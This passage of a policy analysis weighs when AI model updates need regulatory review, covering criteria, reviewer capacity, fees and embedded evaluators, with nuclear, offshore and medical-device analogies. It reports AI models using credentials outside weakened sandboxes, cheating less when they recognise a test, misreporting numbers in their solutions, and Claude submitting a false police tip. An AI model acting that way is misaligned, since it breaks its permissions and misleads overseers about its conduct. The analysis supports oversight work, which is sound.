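None of these triggers directly measures what a model does when it has some freedom to act. Anthropic tests this in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that the model is not supposed to leave. In one set of tests, Anthropic weakened the sandbox and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2 despite its quite different name.

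A model's conduct can therefore change more than tenfold while its name changes from 5 to 5.2. The change may have been spread over two updates, since Mythos 5.1 came in between, but a rule that required review only for new whole-number versions would have missed both.

The behaviour improved in this case, but the name doesn't show whether it improved or worsened. If Anthropic had trained the two models in the opposite order, the same rule would have treated a model that exceeded its permissions in 39% of scenarios as a minor revision of one that rarely did.

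A rule based on conduct would catch that, provided the tests reflect how the model behaves in real use. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the improvement in controlled tests, and there is some reason to think that the newest models behave differently in tests than in real use.

### When a model recognises a test

A small experiment illustrates the problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes giving models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of the model's behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in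 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

Suppose a regulator requires a review of any model that cheats in more than 10% of tests. If Fable 5.2 recognises the tests, it cheats in 7% of them and needs no review, although it would cheat in 34% of similar tasks that it did not recognise as tests.

Comparisons between versions can also mislead. The cheating rate falls by 46 percentage points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 when both models know about the test, but by only 23 when neither has been told. The newer model is better on this task, but a test that both models recognised would make the improvement look twice as large.

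These figures come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The extra line might also have worked as a reminder to behave. A wider set of tests gave another reason for caution. In the few cases of cheating recorded there, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. These cases were so rare that they had at first looked like grading errors.

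Anthropic's investigators have looked for the same problem inside its models, using tools that read a model's internal states to check whether awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice. They found such influence in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to ordinary use. Some of it surely would, but a regulator would need to know how much before relying on the figure.

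A model can also fail to recognise that it is acting in the real world. Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude took harmful actions on the real internet, and found that the model had tended to disregard or misread evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic considered these incidents more serious than the similar behaviour described in its earlier system cards. Its pre-release tests had therefore revealed the type of problem but not how serious it could become.

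Developers can partly compensate by running each scenario with and without signs that it is a test, building scenarios from real work, and comparing the results with the model's behavior in a limited release. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the tests.

### A draft test for updates

These cases suggest what a usable rule might look like. The thresholds below are only illustrative. An update would need a review before release if at least one of these statements were true when the developer compared it with the last version the reviewer had accepted:

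1. With its filters off, the model succeeds at a listed dangerous task, such as writing a working cyberattack, at least five percentage points more often.
2. The safeguards stop a share of dangerous requests that is at least one percentage point lower, or a new group of users gets the model with fewer safeguards.
3. The model exceeds its permissions in a share of test scenarios that is at least two percentage points higher.
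4. The model can use tools or company systems that the reviewer did not consider.
5. The developer has less reason to trust its tests, because awareness of testing affects the model's choices at least five percentage points more often, or because the training method is substantially new.

As with the nuclear criteria, meeting one criterion is enough to require review, even if the change brings improvements elsewhere. Each new version is compared with the last accepted one, so a developer cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. The fifth criterion, included because of San Onofre, makes serious doubt about the evidence a reason for review, which the NRC's guidance does not.

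The developer would also send the reviewer a short notice of every update, including those made during a review. The FAA might have looked at MCAS again if it had received a one-page note that the software now activated at low airspeed and had more control over the aircraft.

### Trying it on three updates

Suppose a developer adjusts its cybersecurity filter because customers complain that it blocks ordinary debugging. On 2,000 dangerous requests that the engineers had never seen, the accepted filter stopped 1,980 (99%) and the new one stopped 1,976 (98.8%). Chance alone could produce a difference that small, and nothing else about the product has changed, so the developer notifies the regulator and releases the update.

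A month later, the firm adjusts the filter again. This version stops 1,958 of the requests (97.9%). That is 0.9 points below the previous filter but 1.1 points below the accepted one, so it needs a review. The 1.1-point drop means that 42 dangerous requests get through, up from 20.

Next, suppose the developer gives its model a short round of extra training to improve its coding. The training adds less than 1% to the model's total compute, and the name stays the same. But with the filters off, the model now writes a working attack for 31% of the software flaws in a test set, up from 12%. The update needs a review under the first criterion, although a rule based on compute or names wouldn't have required one.

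The company could argue that customers are no worse off because its filter blocks requests to write attacks. That may justify accepting the update quickly, but it doesn't justify skipping the review, because the model behind the filter is now more capable and any gap in the filter matters more.

The third update is Mythos 5.2 itself, assuming a reviewer had accepted Mythos 5.1. Its sandbox result would be very unlikely to trigger a review, because 3.1% is already close to zero. But Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding vulnerabilities, as quoted by Pogorelec. That gain would probably meet the first criterion. The share of transcripts in which awareness of testing affected a choice also rose by eight points, which meets the fifth criterion. The update would therefore need a review on two grounds, even though the most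 widely reported safety figure had improved greatly.

If models keep getting better at recognising tests, most major versions will have to go to the reviewer under the fifth criterion. That is probably right while nobody can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but it makes the rule less selective than it looks.

### Checking the company's sorting

Under the draft, the developer still runs the tests and applies the criteria, and the tests cover only the dangerous tasks on the list. If a model acquires a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of, the developer could follow the rule carefully and still release the model without a review.

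A regulator can reduce this risk by choosing some of the supposedly minor updates at random and examining them itself. San Onofre shows that the regulator should do more than read the company's reasoning. NRC inspectors read Edison's evaluation before the new generators went into service and found nothing wrong, because the evaluation rested on the same mistaken design calculations. For an AI model, the regulator would do better to run its own tests, including some the developer has never seen. Testing a copy of a model is far easier than testing a spare steam generator.

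The regulator also has to keep reviewing what firms submit. San Onofre's operator submitted six updates to the plant's safety report over ten years, but according to World Nuclear News, NRC staff documented reviews of only two.

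## Can reviewers keep up with the pace of AI releases?

The San Onofre nuclear plant had six updates in ten years, while the three leading American AI developers together release six models about every six weeks. Even a good test for which updates need review will not help much if the reviewer can't keep up with the ones that do.

### Counting the releases

According to endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions, Anthropic released 15 Claude models in 2026 up to 9 November. The site also lists 21 OpenAI language models from 2026, excluding image and audio models. Google's changelog lists eight general-purpose Gemini models up to 13 October, including two previews. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* adds three more by early December: Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. These lists total 47 models in eleven months.

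Many of these came out in pairs or groups, which a reviewer might treat as one submission. Most were also updates, at least by the companies' own numbering. Only 12 of the 47 began a new whole-number generation, such as GPT-6. Axios described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, as "upgraded versions".

| Developer | Models in 2026 | Separate launches | Models in a new whole-number generation |
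|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 21 | 14 | 4 |
| Google | 11 | About 10 | 4 |
| Total | 47 | About 36 | 12 |
| Yearly rate | 51 | 39 | 13 |

The number of releases that would need a review is probably between 12 and 47. Twelve is too low because Mythos 5.2 would have needed a review under the draft test for updates, even though its name suggests a minor update. Forty-seven is too high because the list includes small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 nano, which are unlikely to be the first to do anything dangerous.

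A count of flagship models gives a figure in between. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) counted eight from Anthropic and six from OpenAI by 22 September, or one every 19 days between the two companies (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*). Ten Chinese developers had released at least 28 more, so a reviewer that also had to test foreign models would have about three times as many flagships to examine.

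None of these counts includes the smallest changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five adjustments to ChatGPT between January and May 2026 that did not produce a new model, such as a more conversational default personality. In one of them, on 4 February, OpenAI restored a setting that controls how long a model thinks before answering, after unintentionally lowering it in January. The company could not have submitted the January change for review in advance because it did not know it was making it.

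The releases also bunch together. The three companies released none of the 47 models in January and nine in September. Four of those nine came out in the first three days of the month and the other five between the 22nd and the 29th. Google's four Gemini 4 models followed between 13 October and early December.

The pace of releases could slow, but a reviewer that planned for fewer releases based on AI companies' statements would be taking a considerable risk. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, a digest of news reports, noted on 1 December that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over safety concerns, and that OpenAI had echoed, without specifics, Anthropic's call to pace AI development.

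### What changes during the wait

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon of the best models, mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

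At that rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would grow about 1.2-fold during the executive order's 30 days and about 1.8-fold during the three months for a material change offshore. If the best models could do 20-hour tasks when an offshore-style review began, newer ones could do 36-hour tasks by the time it ended.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would put the three-month growth between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

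It is harder to know what 1.8-fold growth means for risk. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A longer horizon on software tasks is also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

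A fixed wait does not slow progress as long as a developer can submit its next model while the reviewer is still examining the last one. If every model waits 30 days, customers are always 30 days behind, but the models they receive improve as quickly as before. The UK offshore regulator does not allow overlapping submissions for a single platform, which limits each platform to about four rounds of changes a year. Anthropic launched models on 12 separate dates in 2026, so under the same rule it would have had to combine or abandon most of its launches.

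A long review could outlast the product. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 56 days later began sending its customers' requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that Google will also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, 63 days after its general release. If customers had been using either model during a 90-day review, Google would have replaced it before the reviewer reached a decision. Under such a rule, Google would presumably release less often and put more changes into each model, which would give the reviewer fewer but harder cases.

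### Staff and money

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In a letter asking for more money, House members (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's total funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026.

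IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $15 million pays for at most 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contractors.

Almost everyone who has looked at CAISI's budget thinks it is too small. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run basic tests for the most serious risks, and $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told Obernolte in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). A NIST budget slide shows a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, which is only slightly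 more than IFP's estimate for basic testing.

Britain spends a larger share of its government budget on AI evaluation than the United States does. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. That is more than fifty times CAISI's funding in 2026.

However, only a small part of IFP's $84 million would pay for reviewing models. Running evaluations and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million, not counting computing and support staff. Developing the tests and standards would cost $24.6 million. CAISI could therefore do a good deal of reviewing on its present budget if someone else built the tests and it had no other duties.

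IFP looks optimistic in expecting many of CAISI's tests to last for years once built, freeing staff for other work. 新智元 gives the example of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark meant to measure reasoning rather than memory. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading model scored 0.37%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard version and 99.9% with specially designed supporting software. A test of dangerous skills might last longer, but once every new model passes it, it no longer helps reviewers tell the models apart.

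There is little public evidence on how long government testing takes. In two cases from the summer of 2026, the government acted quickly, lifting its ban on Fable 5 after 18 days and its restrictions on GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. But senior officials were following both cases closely, which they would not do for a routine update, and the government may have begun testing GPT-5.6 earlier. METR's work gives a better idea of what happens without that attention. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may publish measurements some time after a release or skip the release altogether. METR can skip releases because it chooses what to evaluate, but a regulator whose approval was compulsory could not.

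Regulators in other industries take much longer, but they also charge for the work.

| Review | Usual target | Who pays | Growth in AI time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered AI model, under the executive order | Up to 30 days | The federal budget | 1.2-fold |
| Material change to a UK offshore platform | 90 days | The operator, at £332 an hour | 1.8-fold |
| Major change to how a US medicine is made | 4 months | Drug companies, through yearly fees | 2.2-fold |
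| New US medicine, standard review | 10 months, after a 60-day filing check | The applicant, more than $4 million, plus yearly fees | 6.9-fold |
| US reactor licence amendment | About a year | The operator, by the hour | 10-fold |

These reviews are slower partly because reviewers examine much more than a set of test results. An FDA reviewer, for instance, may have to work through several clinical trials. Nobody has shown that an AI review needs ten months or that reviewers could do it properly in one month.

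### A queue with little slack

Averages hide the main problem, which is that submissions do not arrive evenly. Suppose a reviewer can complete 50 reviews a year, so that each takes about a week. If submissions arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from submission to decision, in years, is:

1 / (reviews the office can complete in a year − submissions in a year)

With 40 submissions a year, the average wait works out to a tenth of a year, or about 37 days. Increasing submissions by a fifth, to 48, makes the wait five times as long, or half a year.

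| Submissions a year | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (new generations only) | 26% | 10 days |
| 39 (one for each launch) | 78% | 33 days |
| 40 | 80% | 37 days |
| 48 | 96% | 6 months |
| 51 (one for each model) | More than 100% | No limit, as the backlog keeps growing |

The wait rises so steeply because an office that is nearly full takes a long time to recover from a busy month. If four extra models arrive at once, an office with room for ten more reviews a year clears them in about five months, but one with room for only two more needs two years. Quiet months don't make up for this, since reviewers cannot examine a model that nobody has submitted.

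Rejections can also cause long delays. If 40 models arrive each year and a fifth fail, the developers will fix those eight and resubmit them. The office then has 48 reviews to do a year, and the average wait rises from 37 days to half a year. A strict reviewer therefore needs more capacity than a lenient one, even if both receive the same models.

By the same arithmetic, spare capacity is good value. An office with 48 submissions could cut the wait from half a year back to 37 days by increasing its capacity from 50 reviews to 58, or 16%. The queue would stay short because staff would be idle for a sixth of the year, though a finance ministry might see them as underused.

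These figures are illustrative. The capacity of 50 is invented, and the formula assumes that a single team has been taking submissions in order for long enough for the average to settle. If every review took the same time, the average at 48 submissions would fall from six months to about three. With five teams working in parallel, each taking about 36 days per review, the average would be about 57 days at 40 submissions and 200 at 48. Real releases also cluster more than random ones would, as they did in September, which makes the waits longer.

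The formula also leaves out how people respond. Developers facing a six-month queue would hold back minor updates, and officials would move the most urgent models to the front. An overstretched office might also rush its reviews, which would keep the queue short but make the reviews worse.

### Approvals just before the deadline

American drug regulation provides some evidence on that last possibility. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and in return the FDA commits to deciding most applications by a deadline. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals clustered in the two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had several times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and were also more likely to need the FDA's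 most serious type of warning.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the differences were not statistically significant after correction. Carpenter and colleagues reanalysed the data and stood by their main conclusion. Companies withdraw few drugs for safety reasons, so reclassifying one or two can change the result substantially. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues in the American Journal of Political Science again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems.

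Even if the pattern is real, haste may not explain all of it. Difficult drugs take longer to assess, so more of them would reach the final two months whatever the reviewers did. Still, an official with a week left plausibly asks fewer questions than one with three months.

When FDA misses a deadline, it embarrasses the agency, but the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the model could go on sale anyway, so CAISI's staff would be under more pressure to finish something in time. They would not be under pressure to approve the model, because CAISI could not block its release. The more likely failure is a superficial report that misses a problem.

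Researchers could study FDA's deadlines because its approval dates and later withdrawals are public. They could not study CAISI in the same way if it did not publish its results. In a letter dated 26 June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### Charging for reviews

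Fees are the most obvious remedy, because a regulator that charges for each review gains money as its workload grows. If the three developers counted above covered a $100 million annual budget for CAISI, and it did 50 reviews a year, each review would cost $2 million. That is less than half of FDA's fee for reviewing a new drug, and trivial for companies of this size.

Even with funding, reviewers are slow to hire. IFP based its estimates on a top civil-service salary of $195,200 and notes that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal cap. Frontier developers compete for the same people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that establishing CAISI in law would help protect it from political interference and might also attract more talent, since a hostile administration could not so easily abolish it.

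Fees can also make a regulator too eager to please the companies that pay them. The risk is greater if companies negotiate deadlines as well as fees, as drug companies do with the FDA. An hourly charge, like the one for offshore safety cases, at least pays the regulator for the extra time a difficult case takes.

### Reviewing a series together

Reviewers could also reduce the number of submissions by grouping models that the same company launches on the same day. This would cut the yearly total from 51 to about 39. In the example, the backlog would no longer keep growing, and the average wait would be 33 days. Grouping clearly makes sense for Fable and Mythos, because the reviewer would test the same underlying model once and then examine two sets of safeguards. It would save much less work for a large model and a cheap one that happen to share a launch date, so the real gain would be smaller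 than the formula's estimate.

A reviewer could go further and accept a series of releases in advance, much as the FDA does with a predetermined change control plan. The developer would submit Fable 6, for example, with limits that Fable 6.1 and 6.2 must stay within. This would suit filter adjustments and style changes, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.2, which was much better than Mythos 5.1 at finding software vulnerabilities. Reviewers spend most of their time on releases like that one, so advance acceptance would probably do more to remove trivial submissions than to shorten difficult reviews.

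### Letting software do the testing

Much of the testing can be automated. A regulator can keep a secret set of questions, put them to every new version overnight, and compare the answers with those of the last accepted version. Offshore inspectors have no similar way to test a compressor. For small updates, this automated comparison might be the entire review.

People have to interpret the results. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether the model solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. Evaluators also have to experiment with the tools and instructions they give a model, because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless.

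Testing takes more human work as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Somebody has to do such a task to establish how hard it is. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks of that length would take 4,050 hours, or about two working years. At the current rate of growth, the equivalent tasks a year later would be ten times as long and would take twenty working years. METR already has some tasks that none of its human testers completed, and ErnestScribbler notes that METR had to use rough estimates of how long those would take.

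To decide whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, a regulator needs tests harder than anything the model can already do, though it does not need to know the model's exact time horizon. Fewer and fewer people will be able to write or check such tests.

### Private testers

Licensed private testers could add capacity faster than a government agency, because they can hire without civil-service rules and open new offices when demand rises. This would be especially useful in a month like September. But Sexton warns that testers paid by the companies they audit could end up approving systems without real scrutiny, and that private firms would have more trouble than an agency getting classified information. The second problem matters most for cyber capabilities, where the executive order relies on a classified test.

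It is also unclear where the testers would come from. METR, one of the most experienced private evaluators, is itself short of capacity. If a new law created five licensed firms, they might at first hire mainly from METR, CAISI and each other, which would give the country more testing organisations but not many more people who can do the tests. Khan also points out that if Congress overrode state AI laws before the federal testing system was ready, there would be a period with neither.

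### Evaluators inside the company

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

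Embedding evaluators in AI companies could shorten reviews considerably, because the evaluators can start work while a model is still being trained. By release, they may already know which tests gave odd results and which the company decided not to run. They can also examine internal deployment.

But these arrangements are voluntary, and the evaluators report on the company but don't decide what it may release. The companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

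METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing.

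Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would be valuable to its competitors. But METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Outside experts who might have helped interpret it cannot see it.

A regulator could avoid most of this problem by requiring the full report and letting the company redact only the public copy. It would still need a few staff who could understand the evidence and disagree with the evaluators, but far fewer than it would need to test 50 models a year from scratch.

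## Does review before a change prevent harm that later correction cannot?

Prior review delays changes even when the regulator is well staffed. The delay is worthwhile only if the review prevents harm that the company could not have corrected afterwards. There is some evidence on whether it does, because Britain has made offshore operators wait for acceptance since the 1990s and American regulators have reviewed thousands of changes to medical devices.

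### Offshore safety since the 1990s

The UK offshore industry has become much safer since Piper Alpha. *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* (Vinnem, 2023) dates the last fatal major accident there to 1989. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) records four deaths in the ten years to 2021, excluding air travel, and a fall in major oil and gas leaks from eight in 2012 to one in 2021. The trade body OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports no major leaks in 2024 for the fifth year running, although HSE's provisional figures include the 2021 leak.

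It is hard to tell how much of this is due to prior acceptance. The 1989 accident came four years before the safety case regulations took effect, and such accidents are so rare that a decade without one is little evidence of whether prior acceptance prevents them.

Leaks are more common, so researchers can look for a trend in them. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, found that leaks per installation fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% in total, after allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. When they also allowed for the oil price, the estimated fall was 0.8% a year in one statistical model and 5.1% in another, and neither result was statistically significant. They also had no figures from before the regulations and no comparison with a country without them.

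The later figures are ambiguous too. HSE's leak rate, which adjusts for oil and gas production, was 67 in both 2012 and 2021. But the 2021 rate seems to include spills of fluids such as helicopter fuel, which the 2012 rate left out. Without those spills, the 2021 rate would be about 51, or a quarter lower.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* cites industry data showing that offshore workers died at about five times the rate per hour worked in the United States as in Europe between 2004 and 2009. But the two regions differ in much more than whether a regulator accepts safety cases. Vinnem found that the rate of deaths in everyday offshore accidents fell about tenfold between 2004 and 2021 among the members of an international industry association, so something other than the British rule must have been making offshore work safer.

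HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) used risk calculations from 13 safety cases to estimate that planned improvements would cut expected deaths on those installations from 4 a year to about 1.2. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the predicted reduction, and HSE thought the regulations were unlikely to be its only cause. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to the Cullen report, which had recommended the regulations.

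The evaluation has better evidence that reviewers find problems. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented it. Almost 45% of a sample of these issues concerned engineering. In response, operators modified equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes, among other changes. Nobody can say how many of the problems would have led to an accident, but the operators had submitted their safety cases without fixing them.

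In surveys reported by Burger (2019) in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, 20 of 21 duty holders and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards. Their experience is some evidence, but most of them had little chance to compare safety cases with an alternative. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends safety cases against criticism from the engineer Nancy Leveson, but agrees with her that few rigorous studies have examined whether they work.

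Prior acceptance also has little effect on how people run a platform from day to day. In 2021, HSE rated 26% of the topics it inspected as poor or worse. Inspectors and investigators recorded 752 failings, of which 141 concerned maintenance and only 18 the management of change. Piper Alpha began with a failure to isolate equipment. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) describes such failures as one of the main causes of leaks, and inspectors were still finding serious examples.

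### Ten thousand changes to medical devices

Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, studied a much larger set of changes. They followed 373 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, that FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, FDA had approved 10,776 *supplements* for these devices, the filings manufacturers use to change an approved device.

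Recalls affected 97 of the devices, including 20 with recalls in the most dangerous category. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall, even though FDA had approved all these changes.

One likely reason is that many of the reviews were shallow. Only 132 of the supplements (1.2%) were of the type that requires clinical data. Two-thirds were notices of manufacturing changes, which FDA normally decides within 30 days. FDA handled 61% of design changes through a route intended for minor ones, although faulty design was the most common cause of recalls.

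The study can't show that the changes caused the recalls. A widely used device probably has both more supplements and more chances for a fault to appear. A company that discovers a fault may recall the devices it has sold and file a supplement to correct the design, in which case the fault led to the supplement. The 28% is less precise than it looks, because the researchers used the square root of the number of supplements in their model. Every change in the study had gone through FDA, so there was no unreviewed group for estimating how many recalls the reviews had prevented.

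FDA's records often do not show whether a particular change caused a later problem. In 2010 FDA approved a new design for the bend relief, a part of the HeartMate II, which is a pump that helps a failing heart. In 2012 the pump was recalled, in the most serious recall category, because bend reliefs were becoming disconnected. Dubin and colleagues point out that the recall database does not show whether the new design caused this.

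Two older cases, Sprint Fidelis and Riata, are clearer. Both were leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. They reached the market as supplements to devices that FDA had approved in the mid-1990s, through routes that did not require clinical data. The leads failed at high rates, and investigators linked them to several deaths. By the time of the recalls, in 2007 and 2011, surgeons had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients. A recall stops further implants, but a patient who already has a faulty lead must either live with it or have an operation to remove or replace it. FDA had reviewed these changes before they took effect, but not deeply enough to prevent harm that was very hard to undo.

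### When is a review worth the wait?

A simple formula helps to separate the questions. A review before a change is worth the wait when:

p × q × L × (1 − r) > cost of the delay

Here p is the chance that the change is harmful, q is the chance that the review catches the harm, L is the loss if nobody stops it, and r is the share of that loss the company could avert by correcting the change later.

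Suppose a new AI model has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion loss, and a review would catch the problem half the time. If later correction would avert half the loss, the review is worth 1% × 50% × $20 billion × 50%, or $50 million. A 30-day wait that costs the developer and its customers $3 million a day would cost $90 million in total, which is more than the review is worth. If later correction would avert none of the loss, the review is worth $100 million, which is more than the wait would cost.

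| Share of the loss that later correction averts | Value of the review | Worth a $90 million wait? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 million | No |
| 50% | $50 million | No |
| 10% | $90 million | Break-even |
| None | $100 million | Yes |

Shortening the review to 15 days would reduce the cost of the wait to $45 million, and the review would be worth more than that even when later correction averts half the loss. But if the rush cut the reviewers' chance of catching the problem from 50% to 40%, the review would be worth only $40 million, less than the cost of the wait.

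If later correction averts half the loss, a 0.1% chance of harm makes the review worth $5 million, and a 5% chance makes it worth $250 million. All these figures are invented, but in practice the probability of harm is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, so two people who agree about everything else could reasonably disagree about whether to wait for the review.

The formula also leaves out the extra care that companies take when they know a review is coming. HSE suggested in its 1995 evaluation that this care might have at least as great an effect as the assessment itself. If the two effects were equal, the review in the first calculation would be worth $100 million instead of $50 million, which is more than the cost of waiting. If the prospect of a review made companies complacent instead, the review would be worth less than $50 million.

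Customers may also notice the same faults as reviewers. If a tester can find a problem in a day, customers will often report it in the first week, when the company can still avert most of the loss. The relevant r is therefore the value for problems that reviewers would catch, which may be higher than the average for all problems. Review is most useful when it looks for faults that would otherwise stay hidden until they did serious damage.

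### Taking back a hosted model

A *hosted* model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can usually withdraw it or restore the previous version within hours, as Anthropic showed when it took Fable 5 offline. A heart lead or an offshore compressor is much harder to withdraw or replace. This difference weakens the case for making the developer of a hosted model wait for regulatory acceptance.

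Even if a change is easy to reverse, the developer has to notice the problem first. OpenAI accidentally lowered a ChatGPT setting in January 2026 and did not restore it until February, although doing so was presumably easy.

Suppose a fault does its damage evenly over 100 days. If the developer withdraws the model on day 10, it averts 90% of the loss, so in the example the review would have been worth $10 million. If the developer withdraws it on day 60, it averts only 40%, and the review would have been worth $60 million. Better monitoring can therefore prevent some of the harm that a review would prevent, without delaying the change.

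But some harm happens all at once and cannot be undone, even when the model is hosted and easy to withdraw. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing it will not restore deleted records or erase the attack code from the attacker's laptop. Withdrawal may prevent the next attack, but only if the developer discovers the first one quickly.

### Published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can publish a corrected version later, but they cannot make anyone delete the old one, and they cannot add new filters to copies that run on other people's computers. A skilled user can also retrain a copy to weaken its built-in safeguards. Reviewers of such a release therefore have to assess what the model could do after someone has tried to remove those safeguards.

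Once a model is published, its developer can do very little to correct problems, so the case for review before release is much stronger than for a hosted model. Others can still respond. For example, if the model is good at finding flaws in software, the software's makers can fix those flaws.

If a comparable model is already available, publishing another adds little danger, so L in the formula should include only the harm that the new release adds. Publishing weights also has a benefit that hosting lacks, because people who already have the model can keep using it even if the government sends a letter like the one that cut off Fable 5's customers. A 30-day review delays that benefit by a month, but a dangerous release may be permanent.

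The decision to publish a model's weights deserves a review even when the model has not changed. Suppose a company has hosted a model safely for a year and then releases its weights. The model's training, name and test scores are the same, but the company can no longer withdraw it. The theft of a hosted model's weights has much the same effect, so a reviewer also needs to know how well the company protects them.

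### Harm before release

Rules tied to release do not cover harm that a model causes while the company is testing it or using it internally. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was one of the incidents on real websites that Anthropic reported in October. The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. But detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

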